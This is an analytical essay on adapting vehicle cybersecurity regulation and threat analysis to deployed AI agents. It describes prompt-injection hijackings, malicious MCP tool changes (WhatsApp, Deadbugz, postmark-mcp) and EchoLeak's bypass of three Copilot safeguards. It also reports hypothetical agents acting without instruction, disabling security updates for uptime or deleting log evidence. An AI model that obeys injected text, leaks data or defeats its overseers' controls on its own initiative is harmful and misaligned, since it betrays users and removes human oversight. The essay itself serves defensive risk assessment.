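# Cybersecurity management of deployed AI agents: what vehicle security approval, threat analysis and update rules teach

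## Background: how cars came under security rules, and how AI agents are attacked

Vehicle cybersecurity is the protection of a car's computers, networks and software against people who would misuse them. UN rules in force since 2021 make it a condition of selling a car in Europe and in partner markets such as Japan and Korea. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tools, over many steps, towards a goal. It may browse the web, send mail, write code, spend money or operate machines. A stranger far away can misuse an agent that is already in customers' hands, a problem carmakers met with their own products a decade ago. The vehicle rules offer a worked-out procedure for that problem, although some of its assumptions fail for a product that runs on a learned model.

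### The Jeep attack of 2015

In the summer of 2015, American security researchers Charlie Miller of Twitter and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive published a way to control parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network without touching the car. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) documented the whole attack.

The attack began at the entertainment unit, the dashboard computer that runs the radio, navigation and climate controls. The unit had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network, which exposed a service meant only for passing messages between programs inside the unit. The service required no password, and one of its functions ran any command it received. Sprint did not block traffic between devices on its network, so any Sprint device in the country could reach the car. Valasek confirmed this by reaching the Jeep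 in St. Louis from Pittsburgh.

That access let the researchers control the radio and air conditioning and read the car's position. Controlling the steering and brakes took another step. In a modern car, small computers called electronic control units run separate functions and exchange messages over an internal network, the CAN bus. The Jeep's designers had not put steering on a separate network. The entertainment unit's main processor could not send messages on the CAN bus, but it could rewrite the software of a second chip that could. Miller and Valasek remotely installed a modified version of that software and could then send messages to the control units for the engine, brakes and steering.

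The attack could disable the brakes or turn the wheel only at low speed, because both required workshop commands, which most control units ignore once the car moves faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour. The Jeep also handled forged messages better than the Toyota Prius that the researchers had studied earlier. When the Prius's brake controller received contradictory messages, it acted on whichever arrived more often, whereas the Jeep's switched collision prevention off.

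Much of this had been done before. In 2010 researchers from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego stopped a car's engine and interfered with its brakes by injecting messages into its internal network. Critics replied that anyone with physical access to a car could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same groups did it remotely. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notices of software flaws, cited that work in its notice on the Jeep. The researchers did not identify the car or explain the attacks in detail, whereas Miller and Valasek did both for a model that people were driving.

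The researchers had told Fiat Chrysler about the exposed service in October 2014 and about the mobile route in May 2015. The company released a software fix on 16 July 2015 and filed a recall on 23 July, three days after NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, received the researchers' report. NHTSA had no crashes or injuries on file. According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, three times the upper end of the estimate the researchers had made by scanning the Sprint network. The company said it had not determined the flaw to be a defect in the legal sense and was recalling the cars to protect its customers. It also said that exploiting the flaw required physical access to a vehicle and a long period of programming. The researchers did need both to develop the attack, but the finished attack needed no contact with the target, and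 later attackers would not have to repeat the work of finding the flaw.

FCA US mailed owners a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, with a USB drive they could use to install the update at home. They could also have a dealer install it in about half an hour. By the company's first progress report, in October 2015, 537,305 vehicles had the fix, or 38 percent. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) put the figure at 80 percent the following July, and FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) put it at almost 99 percent. Sprint, by contrast, blocked the long-range route to every car at once, on 22 July 2015 according to the recall record or 24 July according to the researchers. An attack over Wi-Fi was still possible at a range of about 30 metres.

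### The rules that followed

Binding international rules arrived five and a half years after the recall, as two UN regulations. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, from UNECE, the UN commission that harmonises vehicle rules, obliges a carmaker to run a cyber security management system (the processes and responsibilities by which it handles cyber risk over a vehicle's life) and to assess and treat the risks of each vehicle type. R156 governs software updates, so that a car that was secure and lawful at sale stays so after its software changes. Two non-binding standards describe the engineering work behind these regulations: ISO/SAE 21434 covers security engineering, including threat analysis, and ISO 24089 covers software updates. According to *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance* (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024), a carmaker that follows ISO/SAE 21434 can be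 confident of working on the principles of R155, but only the regulation has legal force. R155 took effect in January 2021. The EU applied it to new types of car from July 2022 and to existing types from July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. In the United States, where the Jeep recall took place, NHTSA published non-binding best practices.

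Type approval is a public authority's permission, given before sale, to sell every unit of a product design. Under R155, the authority or a test organisation working for it checks the maker's documents and tests a sample vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not met the requirements.

### The parts of an AI agent and one run of its loop

A language model predicts what is likely to come next in a text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding other components. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists these components as external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

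In a mail assistant, for example, the tools are functions that search the mailbox and open or send messages. The data source is the mailbox. The memory may hold notes from earlier sessions, such as how the user likes to sign off, and a planning workflow splits a larger request into steps. The developer writes standing instructions, which the model receives at the start of every run, and somebody decides which accounts and folders the tools have permission to access. All of this, plus the model version, makes up the agent's configuration.

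Suppose the user asks the assistant to find out when the caterer can deliver and to confirm the earlier time. The software combines the standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to search the mailbox for the caterer's name. The model cannot run the search itself, so the software does, with the access rights of the user's account, and adds the results to the end of the text. The model then receives the whole longer text and outputs a request to open the most recent message. The software opens it and adds the contents. On the third pass, the model outputs a short reply accepting the ten o'clock delivery, with a request to send it, and the software sends it. On the fourth pass, the model outputs a sentence for the user with no tool request, which ends the run. Unless the developer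 has built in a confirmation step, nobody looks at the reply to the caterer before it is sent.

### Why an email can redirect the assistant

By the third pass, the text contains words from the developer, the user and the caterer, and the task required including the caterer's. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) identifies this as the weak point of mail assistants in general, because they routinely add untrusted messages to the model's input before it next decides about tools.

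The message might also contain a sentence asking the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. That sentence would enter the text the same way the delivery times did. If the model then outputs a request to find and forward the statement, the software will comply, because the request is correctly formatted and the user's account has the necessary permissions. A prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, which the agent then treats as an instruction. Researchers call this form indirect because the attacker never types anything into the assistant. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses a similar example, with a passport number instead of a bank statement, and attributes the failure to language models' difficulty in telling legitimate instructions from untrusted data.

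In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not handle data and instructions separately; there is "only ever 'next token'". Developers can make an injection less likely to succeed by labelling some passages as data and by training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions. But the model still has no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

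Mixing data and commands is an old problem in computer security. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could operate the switch by whistling. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, explains that a new signalling standard ended this in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. He places prompt injection in the same family of flaws, along with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into what should be an ordinary entry. David C accepts the likeness but considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database can receive the command and the entry separately and will then never run the entry as a command. Nobody has found an equivalent for a language model. David C would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused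 deputy is a component with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The accompanying advice is to ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly, and to decide on that basis which tools the agent should have.

An attacker needs little access to attack a mail agent. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), the attacker controls only the content of an email that reaches the victim, and cannot alter the agent's standing instructions or software, the user's request or the mail service. The paper also describes injections that contain no commands. Text that imitates a technical notice from the mail system can mislead an agent about the state of the mailbox, and the agent may then take a harmful action because it appears to be the next step in a routine procedure. A filter that looks for suspicious commands could easily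 miss such text.

### Takeover, hijacking and uninstructed action

Damage done through an agent can look the same from outside but have different causes. One is a takeover, in which an attacker gains control of the accounts, servers or software that run the agent. The Jeep attack was a takeover, since by the end the car was running the researchers' code. The agencies' guidance describes the equivalent for agents. Agents identify themselves to other services with secret keys, and a thief who obtains a key can act under the agent's name, bypassing any restraint in the agent's own behaviour. In one scenario from the guidance, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert.

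In a hijacking, the attacker uses the agent's inputs to redirect it to the attacker's task, without altering its software. The forwarded bank statement is one example. In another, from the guidance, a phishing email persuades a mail-monitoring agent to download malware, so a hijacking can also prepare a takeover. The input can also come from an insider. In another scenario, an employee with no special rights asks a maintenance agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, and it deletes the evidence in the logs.

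An uninstructed action occurs when an agent exceeds its limits without direction from an attacker, its operator or anyone else. The guidance gives the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates because installing them requires a restart.

US agencies now have a formal category for this last event. In October, the US standards agency NIST issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The document uses "super intelligence (SI)" where earlier documents used "AI". It defines an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep it under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that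 neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the action. According to a footnote, actions that result from a prompt injection or a backdoor deliberately built into the model count as instructed, so they are not treated as the primary cause of a control incident.

Hijacking is still covered by NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes anything that jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority, such as the theft of a bank statement. The two definitions differ in that a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, while the agent is the source of a control incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's system without being directed to. A control incident can also happen outside computing, for instance when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine without authorisation.

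The forwarded message looks the same in the outbox whatever caused it, so investigators need a record of everything the agent had read up to that point to tell a hijacking from an uninstructed action. Even with that record, some cases will be hard to classify. For example, if an injected sentence asks for one file and the agent bypasses an access control to fetch it, the attacker requested the theft, but the agent may have chosen that method without being told to.

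The vehicle rules were written to prevent takeover. R155 defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's "electrical or electronic components", and its annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Several resemble the Jeep attack: unnecessary internet ports left open, an attacker who gets around the separation between networks, and entertainment software used as a way into vehicle systems. A few are closer to hijacking: forged messages, such as false satellite positions; information accepted from an untrusted source; messages with malicious content; and an owner or mechanic tricked into enabling an attack. A car can defend itself against much of this by checking who sent a message and whether it has a permitted form. These checks help a mail assistant far less, because its job is to read free text from strangers, and even a genuine correspondent may unknowingly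 pass on a malicious message.

The annex has no entry for actions an agent takes without instruction. A brake controller that departs from its specification is faulty, and carmakers deal with faults under other safety rules. An agent that switches off security updates to keep a server running is not faulty in that sense, because its components all work and its operator asked for uptime.

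## Assigning responsibility and defining what is covered

Under R155, a carmaker must show that its cyber security management system (CSMS) meets the regulation's requirements before it can win approval for a vehicle. It must also state which vehicles an approval covers. Both tasks are harder with an AI agent, because several companies share control of it and its parts can change from week to week.

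### The management system

UNECE's regulation, R155, requires the CSMS to cover three phases. Development runs until the authority approves the vehicle type, and production lasts as long as the maker builds it. The post-production phase ends only when the last vehicle of the type goes out of use, perhaps decades later. The legal basis for this last phase is open to question. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a request for guidance on how duties such as R155's can continue after production ends. Agents need equally long coverage because customers may keep running a product or tool that its author has abandoned.

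Eight processes run through these phases. The right-hand column gives the nearest equivalent for an agent.

| Process required by R155 | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Managing cyber security in the organisation | Naming the people who decide on models, tools and permissions |
| (b) Identifying risks to vehicle types | Listing what the agent reads and what it can do |
| (c) Assessing, categorising and treating the risks | Rating the routes from untrusted text to a harmful action |
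| (d) Verifying that the maker manages the risks appropriately | Checking that permission limits and confirmation steps work |
| (e) Testing the security of a vehicle type | Trying to hijack the agent before customers use it |
| (f) Keeping the risk assessment current | Reassessing after a change of model, tool or data source |
| (g) Monitoring for attacks and weaknesses, responding, and checking that protections still work | Watching the agent's actions and stopping it if necessary |
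| (h) Providing data for the analysis of attacks | Recording what the agent read and did |

Auditors check both the paperwork and how people use these processes. Under the Italian approval authority's audit criteria, which follow UNECE's official interpretation of R155, a maker fails if its staff routinely bypass the processes to meet business goals, if it accepts vendors' claims without checking them, or if its security rests entirely on users carefully following manual procedures. A mail assistant whose only protection is a user who reads every draft closely would fail on the last point.

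R155 requires that threats needing a response receive one within a "reasonable timeframe", but it gives no number of days. Under the Italian criteria, the maker sets its own deadlines based on how it has classified the risk, justifies them, and shows how it checks that it meets them. The Jeep recall suggests setting separate deadlines for containment and repair, since Sprint's block protected every car at once while the software fix took months to reach most of them. The gap could be even wider for an agent, because a company can withdraw a tool in minutes but must wait for the developer to fix a weakness in the model.

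### Why the carmaker answers for its suppliers

Only a vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under R155, as the Vehicle Certification Agency tells suppliers. The firm that makes an entertainment unit cannot get one for its unit. The carmaker has to find out what risks each supplier brings, pass security requirements down to the suppliers that matter, and prove to the authority that it has done so. If a supplier's part is insecure, it is the carmaker's approval that is at stake. (Who pays for any damage is a separate question, which R155 leaves to contracts and liability law.)

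UNECE's text allows the manufacturer or the supplier to share sensitive information in confidence, but the authority must refuse approval if it has not received enough to assess the vehicle, even if the missing information is a trade secret. Under the Italian criteria, which again follow UNECE, a manufacturer fails if its relevant supplier contracts contain no security requirements. It is also expected to document the division of responsibility. According to the criteria, a manufacturer can bind its direct suppliers and require them to bind their own, but legally binding duties are difficult to pass any further down.

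### What counts as one type of agent

An approval covers a vehicle type, so the regulation has to define when two vehicles are of the same type. Under UNECE's definition, they are if they share the manufacturer's designation and do not differ in the essential aspects of their electronic architecture and external interfaces that bear on cyber security. A new paint colour therefore does not change the type, but a redesigned internal network or an additional wireless connection may change it.

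Assessing only the models that agents run on would require the fewest assessments, but it would miss the difference between an agent that drafts letters and one that pays invoices using the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that almost all ran on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so an assessor who examined those families would cover most of the market. The Index also points out that behaviour critical to safety arises from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. Developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 30.

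The product, meaning the agent as its builder sells it, looks more like a car because it has a name, a manufacturer and a set of features. But it doesn't include what the customer adds. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from different providers, and 20 supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools. HubSpot's Breeze, also in the index, lets a business build agents from templates and decide which actions need approval. Two customers can therefore use the same product to run agents that differ greatly in what they can access and do.

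The configuration at one customer captures all of this. It is the right level for judging what damage a particular agent could do, but it works less well as a unit of approval, because there are at least as many configurations as customers and an exact configuration can go out of date the first time the agent saves a note to its memory. A customer who looks only at its own configuration will also miss faults that it shares with thousands of others, such as a weakness in the model.

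R155's reference to "essential" aspects suggests a compromise. Configurations could count as one type if they have the same model version, tools and permissions, and receive the same kinds of outside text. Changing a user's preferred way of signing off would not create a new type, but adding a payment tool or connecting a mailbox that the public can write to would. Product builders could then assess a few common types in advance, and customers that stayed within one of them could rely on the result. This compromise works only if the tools themselves stay the same, and the cases below show how easily they can change.

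### Five parties and what each controls

At least five parties stand behind a typical agent, although one company may play several of the roles.

| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model | The model's behaviour, for all customers at once |
| Product builder | Its own software and part of how customers use it | Choice of models, default permissions, confirmation steps |
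| Deploying organisation | Its own accounts and data, and what the agent does there | Tools, permissions, data sources, whether the agent runs at all |
| Tool supplier | The requests that reach its tool | The tool's code and description, often without notice |
| User | The task, the result and sometimes the steps between | The request, and approval of single actions |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) compares such chains to those in manufacturing, but warns that no single party has a complete picture of the system or controls the whole chain. Some companies come close to doing so. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent and can see how people deploy it, while HubSpot has only partial visibility of what its customers do with Breeze. Every company in their index had limited control over outside tools.

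There is a good case for holding the model developer accountable. Only the developer can train the model to be less likely to follow injected text, and one improvement reaches every product that uses the model. A regulator would also have few firms to supervise. But the developer does not decide what the agent can access, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) stresses how far the developer's work is from the eventual harm. If David C is right that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection, holding the developer responsible for every hijacking would make it answer for permissions that somebody else granted.

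The product builder is most like the carmaker, since it selects the model, writes the software around it and puts its name on the result. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) centres responsibility on the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intentions, and requires it to protect the user from harm and reject false results from tools. But a builder may know little about what its suppliers and customers contribute. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees the other's contribution. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that agents widen these information gaps, and that requiring providers to disclose what they know does not adequately address such divided responsibility.

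That leaves the deploying organisation, which gives the agent its access, benefits from its work and can switch it off. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that agents and the people around them often treat an agent's owner as responsible, although the agents do not reliably behave as if they answered to that owner. Contract law can support the same view, since an order that an agent places within its remit binds the deployer, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). However, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) objects that recording a downstream company as a system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. Within the company, blame may pass to the employee who clicked "approve". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this reviewer when the records do not show what she was able to see.

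The same work notes that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among all these parties. Naming a single responsible party, as R155 does, would often leave that party without enough power over its suppliers. A carmaker can refuse a part or insist on a test report, but most buyers of a hosted model cannot. A more workable division would make each party responsible for what only it can change, and make whoever combines the parts responsible for the combination. That would be the builder if the customer uses the product as sold, and the customer once they add a tool or widen a permission. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, under which a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Parties would still dispute who is responsible for harm that required both a weak model and broad permissions, as most hijackings do.

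### Tools that change after approval

Tool suppliers are the least visible of the five parties. A supplier offers its tools through an MCP server, a program that may run on the customer's machine or the supplier's. The server also supplies the tool descriptions that the agent's software passes to the model, so a supplier can change part of the model's guidance by rewriting a description. Microsoft (2026) therefore advises companies to review changes to tool descriptions as strictly as changes to the standing instructions.

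In an early demonstration, described in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at the security firm Invariant Labs connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and to a second tool that supplied a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description of the second tool and approved it. The next time that tool's server started, it supplied a different description, which redirected the agent's use of WhatsApp. The agent then sent the attacker the message history it had loaded, without needing to call the fact tool.

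The user still had to confirm each message, but the confirmation window showed only its innocent beginning. The user was not told that the tool's description had changed. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped, because the attack worked entirely through text that reached the model. Almost a year later, *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, recorded that client programs still gave no alert when a tool's definition changed.

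The first malicious MCP server that researchers found in real use stole email without hijacking the agent, which makes the attack closer to a takeover, like the Jeep attack. The security firm Koi reported in September 2025 on postmark-mcp, a package that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Its developer had copied the official code, published it under the same name, and released fifteen versions that worked as promised. The next version, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's address. The agent still did what its user wanted and the tool reported success, so nothing in the model's input showed that anything was wrong.

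Koi guessed that some 300 organisations were losing between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the roughly 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, so the guess is an order of magnitude at best. The developer later deleted the package from the public registry, but this did not remove the copies that people had already installed.

In August 2026, an attacker used a delayed description outside the laboratory. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that formatted and summarised text normally for three calls, then returned new descriptions that steered the agent towards passwords and access keys and included instructions to hide this from the user. A reviewer who tried the tool once or twice would have seen nothing unusual. The attacker proposed adding the server or related files to public software projects 23 times in 74 minutes. The projects had merged none of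 the proposals when Fogel's team checked, so the case is evidence of a method more than of damage.

Malicious changes to tools are hard to spot because most changes are innocent. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6 percent had at some point changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved to a different host. A code scan of 14,353 servers found no openly malicious tool descriptions, though it could not have detected disguised ones. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a customer can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

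Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change across the whole registry. About 12 percent of entries changed within 30 days, and three quarters of the servers with enough observations did not change in 89 days. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's figure covers only servers with several versions and counts changes over their whole history. The registry does not store the tool descriptions that models receive, so neither study could track them, and how often they change is unknown.

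### What contracts and component lists catch

R155's annex lists compromised parts among the threats a carmaker must consider, and carmakers manage this threat largely through contracts. For an agent, a contract can oblige a tool supplier to announce changes, keep old versions available and help after an incident. This works with an established supplier that has a business to lose, but the users of postmark-mcp had only downloaded a package. Koi observes that such tools often bypass vendor reviews and appear in no inventory, so a company may not know it has a supplier to contract with.

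An attack can come through even a legitimate supplier. In an illustrative case from Microsoft, a finance team gives its agent an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves the tool without a separate security review. Someone at the tool's supplier later changes the tool's description, and the agent starts attaching a summary of unpaid invoices to its requests. Every step stays within the agent's permissions. A contract would give the company a claim against the tool's supplier, but the company could pursue it only after someone noticed the problem.

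A component list records the name and version of each piece of software in a product, so that a company can check it against public records of dangerous software. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the public database entry for postmark-mcp, appeared on 26 September, nine days after the malicious version. From then on, a company could have used its list to find which machines to clean, but the list could not have stopped the theft before that date.

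Lists also depend on version numbers, but a tool's behavior can change without a new one. The experiment in *ProbeID* (2026) sent identical requests to tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different answers although every recorded server version stayed the same. At least one was expected to, because it reported current conditions. But a list of version numbers could not distinguish that tool from one that had become malicious without a version change.

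A company can close much of the gap with two further checks. It can store a digital fingerprint of each tool description at approval and require a new approval if the description changes, as Fogel recommends. It can also fix its copy of the tool at one version. Bharti found that re-examining the 5 percent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and so also favours checking whenever a fingerprint changes. Fingerprints would have exposed the WhatsApp and Deadbugz attacks but missed postmark-mcp, where only the code changed. A company that had fixed its copy at an earlier version would have been safe from postmark-mcp. Fixing the version requires holding a copy, so if the tool runs on the supplier's server, the customer can compare descriptions but cannot examine the code.

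### The component that deployers can neither inspect nor freeze

The same difficulty applies to the model, an agent's most important component. R155 requires the maker to identify a vehicle's critical elements and assess their risks. This assumes the maker can find out how those elements work and will keep fitting the same parts it assessed. A carmaker can demand documents for a brake controller, test it on a bench and specify its software version.

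Most organisations that deploy an agent use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. They can send it example text and test its responses, but they cannot examine what produces them, and the developer may alter or retire the model while keeping the same name. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act tacitly treats AI systems as having clear limits at deployment, and their makers and users as having clearly separate roles.

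Freezing a model is easier than inspecting it. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep the file unchanged for years, but even the company that trained the model can learn only a limited amount by inspecting it. Engineers can trace a brake controller's behaviour to particular lines of code, whereas a model's file consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how the model will treat a particular email.

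An authority that applied R155's rule on missing evidence literally would refuse many products built on hosted models, because their builders could not supply enough information about the model, which is the critical component. If the authority accepted the model developer's assurances instead, it would be relying on vendor claims, which the Italian auditors count as a failure. The regulation partly addresses this problem by allowing a supplier to give confidential information directly to the assessor. A model developer could likewise show an assessor test results and change records that it would not show every customer.

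## Analysing threats and rating risks

Once a carmaker has settled who is responsible and which vehicles an approval covers, it must work out how someone could attack those vehicles. R155 lists threats the carmaker must consider but does not prescribe a method for analysing them. ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard behind the regulation, provides one called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Analysts start by identifying what is worth protecting, and end by giving each risk a value from 1 to 5 and deciding what to do about it. Most of this procedure also works for an AI agent, but analysts run into trouble when they list the ways an attacker could get in and rate how easy each one is.

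### The threats that R155 lists

Under UNECE's regulation, the authority must refuse approval if the maker has not performed an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must cover the vehicle's individual elements and how they interact with each other and with outside systems. It must consider every threat in Part A of Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. Part A has seven groups of threats, and the table's right-hand column gives a counterpart for a mail assistant.

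| Group in Part A | Examples from the regulation | Counterpart for a mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Back-end servers | An employee abuses access rights; a cloud provider loses data | An employee of the provider reads customers' mail |
| Communication channels | One attacker poses as many vehicles; a replayed message brings back old software | An email with a forged sender or injected text |
| Update procedures | An attacker fabricates an update, steals the signing key or blocks a genuine update | A tool supplier's account sends out an altered tool |
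| Unintended human actions | An owner unknowingly loads malware; staff skip a security procedure | A user approves a harmful draft unread |
| External connections | A manipulated remote key; a corrupted third-party app; an infected USB stick | A malicious outside tool |
| Data and code | Stolen cryptographic keys; falsified mileage; deleted logs; altered airbag settings | Stolen documents; false notes in the assistant's memory |
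| Weaknesses left in the design | Outdated encryption; developer passwords left in the product; personal data left in a resold car | A test account that still has access to real mailboxes |

The annex also lists possible effects of an attack. One is altered software that still works as before, which describes the postmark-mcp theft well. Security teams could reuse most of this list for an agent's servers, suppliers and staff. However, prompt injection would share a row with forged satellite positions, even though it is the threat that needs the most analysis for a mail assistant.

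### From assets to a risk value

*Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* (Xie and Wang, 2026) demonstrates a TARA on a car that its owner unlocks by Bluetooth. The analysts start with a diagram of the Bluetooth receiver, the body controllers and the data that flows between them. They add the diagnostic and USB ports, which play no part in unlocking, because an attacker might enter there. They then use the diagram to list the assets: the controllers' software, the radio and CAN messages, and the log of identity checks.

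An asset has security properties that it can lose, chiefly confidentiality, integrity and availability. A damage scenario describes the harm from losing one of them, and a threat scenario describes how the loss could happen, for example through tampering with a controller's software. The analysts then look for attack paths, such as one from the diagnostic port to the controller. Another runs from the USB port to the entertainment unit, which the attacker takes over and uses to reach the controller. Xie and Wang repeat this for every interface until they find no more paths.

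Analysts often write down an attack technique where a threat scenario belongs. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, insist on separating the two: "the confidentiality of the diagnostic key is lost" is a threat scenario, while measuring a chip's power consumption to work out the key is one step on a path towards it. By the same rule, prompt injection is a way of bringing about a threat scenario for an agent, rather than a threat scenario itself.

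Analysts rate damage in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) as negligible, moderate, major or severe. In the criteria Xie and Wang give, safety damage is severe if injuries are or may be fatal, and financial damage is severe if the victim might never recover from it. Operational damage is severe if a core function of the vehicle fails, and privacy damage is severe if highly sensitive information is easy to link to a person. The standard considers only harm to road users, though Breier and Hou note that an organisation may add categories for its own assets. A company that deploys an agent would have to add them, because it is often the victim itself.

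Next comes attack feasibility, a rating of how easy a path is. The standard prescribes no method but offers three examples, and the most detailed one adds up points for five factors. More points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou give these values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; 1 week: 1; 1 month: 4; 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
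| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A total of 0 to 13 means high attack feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) gives the same cut-offs. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) rates the expertise needed for an attack path by its most demanding step. Where several paths lead to the same threat scenario, analysts usually rate the scenario by the easiest path.

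Impact and feasibility together determine the risk value. Xie and Wang's matrix has five risk levels, numbered here as very low (1), low (2), medium (3), high (4) and critical (5).

| Feasibility | Negligible impact | Moderate impact | Major impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Finally, the maker decides whether to avoid each risk by dropping the function, reduce it with protective measures, share it, for example with an insurer, or accept it. Xie and Wang reduce every risk rated medium or above. A maker that accepts a risk based on an assumption records its reasons, so that it can check later whether they still hold.

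### One email to a mail assistant

The following example is modelled on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The firm Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email containing injected text. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, the software retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model's answer contains a web address with confidential details built into it. The program that displays the answer loads that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

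The researchers got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list that limited which web domains the program could contact. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers in May, before anyone published the details, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

Suppose a personnel manager uses a similar assistant. It can search her mail and files and answer questions, but cannot send anything. The asset is the confidentiality of the files. The damage scenario is that an outsider obtains employees' health records, and the threat scenario is that the assistant discloses them. Nobody is injured and the assistant keeps working, so the safety and operational damage is negligible. The employees suffer moderate financial damage at most. The privacy damage is severe,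 because health records are highly sensitive and include names.

The overall impact rating depends on how analysts combine these four ratings. According to *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* (Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, 2025), the standard lets analysts concentrate on the most critical category, which makes the overall impact of the leaked records severe. Xie and Wang instead add up scores, giving safety and financial damage ten times the weight of privacy and operational damage. The leaked records then score 100 for privacy and 10 for financial damage, and the total of 110 counts as major. Under those weights, no loss of privacy can be severe by itself, since a severe rating starts at 1,000. Those weights may suit a car, but anyone assessing an office agent should change them first.

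*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* (Stappen, Turan and colleagues, 2026) usefully separates an attack path into the poison path, by which malicious text reaches a place the agent can read, and the trigger path, which makes the agent read it. In EchoLeak, the poison is the email and the trigger is any harmless question that causes the software to retrieve it. An attacker can send the email at any time but has to wait for the question, so the window of opportunity is "easy" (1 point) rather than "unlimited".

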